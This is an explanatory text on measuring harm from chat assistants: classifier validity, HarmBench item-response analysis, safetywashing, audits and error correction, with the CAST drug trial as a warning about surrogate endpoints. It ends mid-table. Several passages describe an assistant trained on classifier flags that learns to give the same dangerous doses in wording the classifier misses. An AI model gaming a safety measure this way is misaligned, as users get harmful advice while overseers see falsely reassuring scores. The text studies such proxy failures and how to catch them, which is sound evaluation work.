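Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this program scored higher than five of the 21 models they tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Caban mentions an agent that did nothing and passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. The chat assistant's developer could try the classifier on an assistant that refuses every request. If the classifier raised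 no flags, its flags could not be measuring harm under a definition that counts some refusals as harmful.

Testing whether a score predicts harm requires following users after the conversation. If 4% of users who received flagged replies came to harm, compared with 2% of the others, a study with 200 users in each group would have about eight cases in the first group and four in the second. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, so a null result would be weak evidence that the score doesn't predict harm. Even a clear difference would not show that the flagged replies caused the harm, because people who receive them may have asked about more dangerous situations. Testing whether reducing the number of flagged replies also reduces harm requires an experiment.

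A classifier may flag replies to one group more often because that group receives worse advice, so unequal flag rates alone do not show that the classifier treats groups differently. The developer has to compare equally harmful replies, for instance by translating 500 dangerous answers into Spanish and checking whether the classifier still flags them. Other parts of the testing procedure can also work less well for some groups. Caban cites research by Seshadri and colleagues on tests in which language models simulate users. Agents succeeded less often, and the simulations were less accurate, for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

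### What causes the score

For Cronbach and Meehl, validity depends on a network of predictions that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The more of these predictions come true, the stronger the case for the test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a stricter definition in 2004. As Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a test meets this definition if and only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the test's results. Correlations can then be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid.

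A classifier might respond only to the names of drugs. Conversations about drugs probably contain more harmful advice than average, so its flags would correlate with harm and might even predict which users come to harm, but the harm would not cause the flags. A developer could discover this by taking 1,000 replies that state a safe dose and changing only the number to a dangerous one. If the flags stay the same, the classifier fails the causal condition, however strong its correlations are. This matters if the developer trains an assistant to avoid flags, because the assistant could learn to give the same dangerous doses without naming the drug.

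The classifier processes a reply before the user acts on it, so harm that happens a week later cannot cause the flag. At most, the flag can respond to how dangerous the reply is. On the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, flags could therefore measure danger but only predict harm, whereas a complaint can be a direct result of harm. Someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl could still accept flags as a measure of harm if enough of the predictions held. On either account, the developer needs evidence that dangerous replies leave people worse off.

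### A worked case: does one attribute explain HarmBench scores?

The causal account also requires that the attribute exists. Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, to investigate whether *harmful refusal*, an AI model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, is a single attribute that could explain its safety scores. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets might plausibly measure harmful refusal, but on three of these the models passed 92% to 94% of items, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the models passed 67%.

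The data form a table of 81 AI models and 398 items, each an attempt to elicit harmful behaviour. The 199 standard items are direct requests, the 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests for protected text. Two language models rated every reply, and a reply passed only if both gave it the top score.

An *item response model* is a statistical model that predicts each pass or failure in such a table. In the simplest version, every AI model has an ability θ, here its tendency to refuse, and every item has a difficulty b:

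probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Items may also differ in how sharply they separate able AI models from less able ones, so a second version multiplies θ − b by a, the item's *discrimination*. With a = 2, a one-unit advantage gives an 88% chance instead of 73%. A third version adds a minimum chance of passing. Software estimates all these numbers together from the table.

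These versions give each AI model a single ability. If harmful refusal is one attribute, one ability should be enough, and any remaining differences between items should come from features such as difficulty. The alternative gives each AI model several abilities, such as one for each of the three item types, and each item depends only on the ability for its type.

Stewart and colleagues compared these possibilities by hiding a random fifth of the table, fitting each statistical model to the rest and predicting the hidden results. They did this five times. Their main criterion was *log-loss*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the statistical model assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

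| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One ability, equal discrimination | 0.330 |
| One ability, varying discrimination | 0.470 |
| One ability, varying discrimination and a floor | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, equal discrimination | 0.263 |
| Three abilities, varying discrimination | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 |

The best statistical model with one ability scored 0.322, which means it gave the actual result a typical probability of 72%. With three abilities, the score was 0.258, a typical probability of 77%. The three-ability score was lower, and so better, in all five repetitions, by 0.060 to 0.067.

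The figure of 0.470 probably reflects a fitting problem. A statistical model that lets discrimination vary can reproduce one that holds it equal, so it should fit the visible data at least as well, yet the paper's other figures imply that it fitted them much worse. The main conclusion still holds, because a model with three abilities also does better than a model with one when discrimination is held equal. A follow-up result is less secure. Without the copyright items, a model with separate abilities for standard and contextual items scored 0.278, against 0.293 for a single-ability model, but the single-ability model was of the type that had fitted badly before. Stewart and colleagues do not claim that this result establishes two distinct attributes.

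Estimated abilities on standard and contextual items had a correlation of 0.79. Estimated ability on copyright items correlated less with both, at 0.45 for standard items and 0.60 for contextual items. A likely reason is that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what an AI model memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. The exact number of abilities is uncertain, since assuming three gave about as accurate predictions as assuming seven.

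### Differences between developers

If harmful refusal were the only thing that affected the results, two AI models with the same tendency to refuse would be equally likely to pass an item, whoever built them. Psychologists call a violation of this *differential item functioning*. To look for it, Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the two companies' odds of passing each item within each band. For example, if six of eight OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in a band pass an item, the odds are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic.

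Differences of that size often arise by chance in such small groups. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest gap in each. They flagged a real item only if its gap exceeded the largest gap in 95% of the simulations. When they matched AI models on a single ability, they flagged 13 of the 398 items, and 17 using a second method. When they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, the totals fell to one and two respectively.

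This result would be expected if the single score combined different abilities and the two developers' models were strong in different ones. It does not prove that explanation, because the separate abilities were estimated from the same items and could have absorbed real differences between developers. The method does distinguish items that function differently between groups from a difference in average performance. Closed models passed 78% of items and open models 51%, but no item functioned differently between them by the same standard.

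Stewart and colleagues list several other limits. The 81 AI models are a convenience sample, and models from the same developer share training methods, so they are not independent. Language models judged the replies, and the strict pass mark discarded the finer ratings. The analysis covers one release of HELM's version of HarmBench, and HarmBench's original scoring method might give different results. The analysis also tests whether a single attribute explains the scores, but doesn't test for causation.

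### What a blended score can still show

Two AI models with equal HarmBench scores can therefore behave very differently. One could pass all 298 standard and contextual items and fail every copyright item. Another could pass all 100 copyright items but only 198 of the others. Both would score 75%, although the second would have complied with 100 requests of the more dangerous kinds.

But a score that blends several behaviours may still be useful. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, so it shouldn't be tested for a single underlying attribute. Total harm may be similar, since overdoses and stolen text have different causes but a measure of their combined damage has to include both. Such a total needs a good reason for the weight it gives each part. HarmBench's average gives every item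 the same weight, so it could serve as a rough summary of how often AI models fail its tests, but not as a measure of one tendency or of the total damage.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also fail the discriminant test by tracking AI models' general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score and compared it with scores on a range of safety benchmarks. The results below are for chat models, and higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

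| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
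| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability, so a developer could present a larger model as a safety advance, which they call "safetywashing". They also point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. HarmBench scores, for example, did not rise with capability in their study, but Stewart and colleagues found that the scores blended several behaviours.

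A measure of harm can be sound even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable assistants make fewer mistakes about drug doses, they do less harm of that kind, and a sound measure of that harm would follow capability. The correlation then shows that the measure adds little to what a capability test already reveals about existing models.

The choice of metric can determine the result. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring how well AI models judge their own uncertainty. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. They consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing methods on a single model but misleading for comparing different models.

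Later research has confirmed parts of this finding and complicated others. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Refusal scores tended to be high where scores for avoiding unnecessary refusals were low, so an assistant chosen only for its refusals might well refuse to help the worried parent.

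The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, an AI model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

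Wang and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark can differ in how strongly they correlate with capability. Across 20 models, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its specificity correlated only 0.16. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation for specificity had been 0.85, so a correlation from a handful of models is weak evidence for or against a benchmark.

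### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues, who combined refusal rates with the frequency of requests, also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) covered only known risks, such as stereotypes or familiar ways of getting round safeguards, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipated. Five adapted known problems from other areas of machine learning, and only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. This is a weakness in content evidence, because a system can do well on almost all these benchmarks and still cause harm that none of them covers.

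Scoring is a further weakness, because 166 of the benchmarks in the review (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that passed or failed. With such a score, an assistant that gives a lethal dose in 50 of a million replies looks safer than one that is rude in 100 of a million. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 relied on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

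Yu and colleagues also found that 143 benchmarks tested single exchanges, which cannot reveal harm that builds up over a long conversation. Only 79 tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the proportions are so uneven that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern.

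### Why a failed test is more informative than a passed one

All these methods are better at showing that a score does not measure harm than at showing that it does. Suppose a sound measure of harm would pass a particular test 95% of the time, and an unsound one would pass it 60% of the time, because many things rise and fall with harm. If the probability that the classifier is sound starts at 50%, a pass should raise it to 61% and a fail should lower it to 11%. Passing five such tests would raise it to 91% if the tests were independent. But if the same language model supplied the comparison scores for all five, the later passes would add very little evidence.

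A classifier could pass every test on January's replies and still miss the harm in the milder wording if the original assistant almost never used that wording.

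## Checking a measure against trusted judgements of harm

Construct validation can show that flags respond to harm, but not how many harmful replies the classifier misses. The developer can't find the classifier's errors from its verdicts alone, so they need another assessment of the same replies. A *reference judgement* is a slower, more trusted assessment, such as a doctor's opinion. An *audit* collects reference judgements on a sample of cases.

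### Running an audit

Take assistant A, which gave 5,000 harmful replies in a million conversations last month. The developer doesn't know that number, only that the classifier flagged 14,450 replies. An audit could have five steps:

1. Choose the reference. Here, doctors decide from a written definition whether each reply was likely to leave the user worse off. They can judge only how dangerous a reply was, so the developer might also contact some users a month later.
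2. Draw one random sample from the flagged replies and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Mix the samples and hide the classifier's verdicts. A doctor who knows that the classifier passed a reply may read it less carefully.
4. Scale up the number of harmful replies in each sample to the whole month.
5. Calculate the sensitivity and specificity, and correct the reported rate.

With 1,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged replies in the audit, the doctors should find roughly the following.

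| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies last month | 14,450 | 985,550 |
| Replies audited | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Judged harmful | 311 | 10 |
| Estimated harmful replies last month | 4,494 | 493 |

The estimated total is 4,987, and the sensitivity is 4,494 / 4,987, or 90%. The same method gives a specificity of 99%. The scaling matters because the doctors read one in 14 flagged replies but only one in 49 unflagged ones. Without scaling, the sensitivity would seem to be 311 / 321, or 97%.

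Nearly a third of the 14,450 flagged replies are harmful, but doctors could read all of them without seeing any of the 500 harmful replies that the classifier missed. They have to read about 2,000 unflagged replies, on average, to find one of those. Even 20,000 reviews leave much uncertainty, since finding ten misses is consistent with anything from about 240 to 910 in the whole month, and so with a sensitivity between 83% and 95%. Even so, the same audit of assistant B, which the classifier wrongly ranked as safer, would find about 81 misses instead of ten.

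The doctors make mistakes too. If they judge one in every thousand harmless replies to be harmful, they will report about 30 misses among the 20,000 unflagged replies instead of the actual ten. The estimated sensitivity then falls to 75%, although the classifier is no worse. A second doctor should therefore check every apparent miss.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe an audit that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. The chance that the audit selects an item depends on

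weight = number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from an existing safety model and directs the audit towards likely violations. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even if the safety model classifies it as harmless. Each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk score affects the precision of the estimate but does not bias it.

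The chat assistant's developer could do something similar with unflagged replies that were nearly flagged. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged replies contains 400 of the 500 misses. If the doctors divided their 20,000 reviews equally between that tenth and the rest, they would find about 42 misses instead of ten. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer would count each miss found in the top tenth as about 10 and each miss found in the rest as about 89.

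Pinterest uses a language model to label the selected items, after comparing its labels with the majority vote of three people. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, so Pinterest words the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, while still requiring it to catch enough violations. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their estimates and confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to substitute complaints for an audit.

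### When an audit finds no harm

If doctors audit n randomly chosen replies and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It holds because, if a share r of replies is harmful, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the doctors must read 30,000 replies and find none harmful. If they find one, the limit rises to about one in 6,300.

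A clean result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence. If the doctors read 1,000 of assistant A's unflagged replies, there is a 60% chance they will find no misses. If they find none, there could still be nearly 3,000 misses in the month by the rule of three, and with that many the classifier would be catching only about 60% of harmful replies.

### Correcting the reported rate

The share of flagged replies depends on the true share of harmful ones, r, and on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to solve that relationship for r. The result, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

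r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For assistant A, this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, which is the correct 0.5%.

When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the audit had measured specificity at 98.6% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would have been 0.05%, a tenth of the true one. At 98.5% it would have been negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a specificity of 96.8%. The paper therefore sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. But three errors in 94 cases are consistent with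 a false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is not good evidence that similar pairs are absent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, their standard error is

√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)

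Here f is the flagged share of n replies, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The audit estimates sp from m₀ harmless replies and se from m₁ harmful ones. With n = 1,000,000, m₀ = 2,000 and m₁ = 200, the 95% interval for assistant A is 0.5% plus or minus 0.49 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating sp.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot audit, then a larger one that focuses on whichever kind of reply contributes more uncertainty. For assistant A, the formula gives a ratio of about 66 harmless replies to every harmful one.

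The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add to 1, because the classifier is then as likely to flag a harmless reply as a harmful one. It also fails if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch the model flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero cannot be used to estimate how common failures are.

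Whether that is right depends on why the model misses failures. If every failure had a 20% chance of detection, a thousand cases without a flag would still imply a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. But if the model always catches some patterns and never catches others, the batch could contain any number of the failures it never catches. The 20% was a share of patterns, so it is safer to assume the second case.

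### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. For the assistant, the estimate is

share of all replies flagged − average of (flag − harm) over the audited replies

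where "flag" is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise, and "harm" is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A false alarm therefore adds 1 to the total error and a miss subtracts 1. A random sample of 21,000 of assistant A's replies would contain, on average, 209 false alarms and 10.5 misses. The average error is (209 − 10.5) / 21,000 = 0.945%, and 1.445% − 0.945% = 0.5%.

The 95% margin of error is

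1.96 × √[ (variance of flag − harm)/n + (variance of flag)/N ]

for n audited replies and N replies in total. The interval needs no assumption about how good the classifier is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that its intervals were valid, while an earlier correction method gave valid intervals only under very strong assumptions.

A valid interval can still be wide. The table compares several ways of using 21,000 reference judgements to estimate assistant A's harm rate of 0.5%, assuming that the judgements are correct.

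| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula | 0.16 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 0.14 |
| Random sample, ignoring the classifier | 0.10 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference with the classifier given less weight | 0.08 |
| 1,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged replies, scaled up separately | 0.05 |

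Standard prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the classifier. The classifier gives the wrong verdict on 10,450 replies in a million, more than twice the number of harmful replies, so its verdicts add more noise than information. If it raised only 500 false alarms in a million replies, the margin would fall to 0.045 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the classifier's contribution by λ, a number chosen to reduce the variance. The best λ for assistant A is about 0.31.

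The audit with separate samples does best because it uses the flags to decide which replies to read. A developer who can choose the sample should probably use this method. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the audit and the reported rate come from different months. Suppose the share of harmful replies rises from 0.5% to 5%, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The classifier then flags 5.45% of replies. Subtracting the old average error of 0.945 percentage points gives 4.5%, which is too low, but the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 5%. Lee and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer the formula. However, the formula assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same, which is a strong assumption if the assistant has changed.

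### Estimating errors without a trusted reference

Even when every available judge is fallible, their pattern of agreement can show how often each one is wrong, provided their mistakes are independent. Suppose two raters never label a harmless reply harmful, and each independently catches 80% of 1,000 harmful replies. Each finds 800, and they find 640 in common. Rater 1 therefore caught 640 of the 800 that rater 2 found, or 80%, which matches rater 1's true sensitivity. Dividing rater 1's 800 finds by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 1,000 harmful replies. The raters found 960 between them, so they both missed an estimated 40.

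*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method, developed for errors in patients' records, that also allows for false alarms. The method starts with a guess about which cases are harmful, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to revise the probability that each case is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

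For example, suppose that the current estimates make 20% of replies harmful, raters 1 and 2 right 90% of the time on both kinds of reply, and rater 3 much less reliable, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. If raters 1 and 2 call a reply harmful and rater 3 does not, the odds that it is harmful are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.8) = 10.1

or a probability of 91%. The next round counts that reply as 0.91 of a harmful one.

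With three raters, there are seven unknowns, namely three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of harmful replies. The raters' verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to use two raters by applying them to two populations. This adds one unknown, the share of harmful replies in the second population, but doubles the independent numbers to six, which matches the number of unknowns.

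*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the probability that both tests are positive in a population with disease rate p:

se₁ × se₂ × p + (1 − sp₁) × (1 − sp₂) × (1 − p)

It also lists three assumptions: that the disease rate differs between the populations, that each test works equally well in both, and that the tests' errors are independent among animals with the same true disease status. If a developer compares two judges on conversations about medicine and about cooking, the judges may well detect a smaller share of the bad medical advice than of the bad cooking advice, which would violate the second assumption.

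Even when all the assumptions hold, the calculation only separates replies into two classes. Identifying the harmful class requires the further assumption that the raters are right more often than they are wrong.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 harmful replies are so calmly worded that neither rater ever notices them, and that each rater independently catches 800 of the other 850. Each rater still finds 800 harmful replies, but they now find about 753 in common. Rater 1's estimated sensitivity is therefore 753 / 800, or 94%, and the estimated total is 850, which leaves out the 150 replies that both raters always miss.

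Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or that every test may work better on severe cases than on mild ones. Language models used as judges have similar reasons to share mistakes, since they often learn from the same text and go through similar training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine such judges with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

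9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A developer could not detect these errors by looking for disagreement within the panel. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, a common measure of disagreement is zero for every unanimous panel, whether right or wrong.

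*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore drops the assumption of independence for language models, and finds that the data then give only a range for the quantity of interest. Reporting a range is more honest when all the judges are similar models, but independence can be a useful approximation elsewhere. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating an imperfect test as perfect. An audit could suffer this larger bias if the developer treats one tired doctor's opinion as the truth.

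These methods also need more data than an audit with a trusted reference. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which concerns a tuberculosis test for cattle, suggests first running a small pilot study with a good reference, then using its results to refine a larger study without one. The chat assistant's developer could likewise pay specialists to assess a few hundred replies and use raters with less expertise for the rest.

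### When more than one rating is defensible

So far, we have assumed that each reply is either harmful or harmless, even if nobody knows which. But raters may have good reasons to disagree, and a single rater may think both answers are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares a *forced choice*, in which such raters have to choose one answer, with a *response set*, in which they mark every answer they consider reasonable.

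Suppose 100 people rate the assistant's refusal to tell a worried parent about a painkiller overdose. The table shows two possible states of opinion.

| Opinion of the refusal | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is reasonable | 30 | 10 |
| Either answer is reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| Only "harmless" is reasonable | 70 | 30 |
| Chooses "harmful" if forced to choose | 30 | 30 |

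In possibility B, 20 of the 60 undecided raters choose "harmful" when forced, so the forced choices are the same as in possibility A. Yet 70 raters find "harmful" a reasonable answer in B, compared with 30 in A. If the developer counts a reply as harmful when at least half the raters find that answer reasonable, the refusal counts as harmful in B but not in A. More forced-choice ratings would not help the developer tell the two possibilities apart.

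The forced choice can also distort comparisons between language models used as judges. If people usually label ambiguous cases "harmless" and a model usually labels them "harmful", the two will seem to disagree even though both labels are reasonable to each. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

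An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes an example with online comments. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to allow a comment.

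| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The better judge thus depends on an opinion that nobody recorded. The models are old, but newer ones would not supply the missing information.

In the same version's simulations, a single rating led to a different decision than the whole population's ratings did for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested. When raters had an explicit option to say that both answers were reasonable, one rating per item worked about as well as three without that option.

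A developer can follow both suggestions at modest cost, but neither settles whose opinions should count. Collecting three ratings does not settle it because disagreement about harm partly reflects differences between people, as Li and colleagues found in *PluriHarms*. Prediction-powered inference does not settle it either, because it corrects the classifier towards whatever the human raters decide. If people disagree about how to treat refusals, the developer could calculate the harm rate twice, counting ambiguous refusals first as harmful and then as harmless, and report both results.

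### What the audit covers

An audit estimates the classifier's accuracy on the current assistant's replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing an audit's estimates of sensitivity and specificity for another model requires assuming that they stay the same. If the developer corrects assistant B's flag rate with the error rates from assistant A's audit, B's estimated harm rate would be 0.44%, which would make B look safer than A, when B actually does harm in 0.8% of its replies.

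A larger audit of the old assistant does little to prevent this. Suppose that in January the assistant used the milder wording in ten of its million replies, all unflagged. The doctors who read 20,000 unflagged replies would have less than a one in five chance of seeing any of them. By June, after training on the flags, the assistant uses the milder wording throughout its replies, so January's estimate of the classifier's sensitivity no longer applies.

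Auditing June's replies would reveal the change quickly. The assistant with the milder wording gives 20,000 harmful replies per million, and the classifier catches 200 of them, so about one in 50 unflagged replies is harmful. Doctors who read only 200 unflagged replies could expect to find about four harmful ones, with a 2% chance of finding none.

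## Testing whether lowering the measure lowers the harm

An audit measures how often the classifier is wrong about one assistant's replies, but not whether training the assistant to get fewer flags will make it do less harm. A *surrogate* is a proxy that people act on because they expect improving it to improve the real outcome. Medical researchers use surrogates because a trial that measures blood pressure is much quicker and cheaper than one that waits for strokes. Patients died from treatments chosen this way before researchers learned that improving a surrogate can fail to improve the real outcome, even when the surrogate is accurate and predicts that outcome well.

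### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra heartbeats that start before the heart has filled. In the 1980s doctors had two reasons to fear the extra beats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with these beats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. There was also a plausible mechanism, because extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*).

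Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic irregular rhythms, although no trial had tested whether they saved lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that many doctors considered a placebo trial unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked.

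The evidence about deaths was much weaker. According to the trial's registry record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but these drugs do much more than suppress extra beats. No other anti-arrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit. People who believed that suppressing extra beats saved lives could discount this because most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. A pilot study of 500 patients, completed in 1986, showed that a large trial was feasible but could not itself measure an effect on deaths.

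The full trial, known as CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded to receive either that drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients had entered the first stage by the end of March 1989 and 1,727 (75%) had responded. The randomised comparison therefore included only patients whose surrogate the drugs could improve.

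In April 1989 the organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial, after the patients had been in it for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

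The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths were of the kind doctors had expected them to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal episodes of dangerous heart rhythm were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for these signs would have had no reason for alarm. The organisers continued to test moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

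*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, reports that the placebo group's rate of death from irregular rhythm was surprisingly low, about the same as that of heart-attack survivors without irregular beats in earlier trials. Irregular beats may therefore have signalled less danger in these patients than doctors had assumed, perhaps because the trial excluded anyone whose beats the drugs could not suppress.

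CAST's conclusions apply to the kind of patients it enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended them too freely to people with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. The complaint is reasonable, and the same caution applies to extending a favourable result beyond the patients studied.

A researcher who concentrates on a surrogate can overlook deaths even when they are in the data. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which 48 patients received the anti-arrhythmic drug lorcainide and 47 received a placebo. Six weeks later, 9 patients on the drug and 1 on the placebo had died. Among the patients still available for testing, 8% of those on the drug and 38% of those on the placebo had severely irregular rhythms. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic and said they had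 not designed the study to assess survival.

### How a good predictor can mislead

Fleming and DeMets state the general lesson: "A correlate does not a surrogate make". They describe four ways a surrogate can fail. The examples in the last column are not theirs.

| Reason for the failure | What it could mean for a chat assistant |
|---|---|
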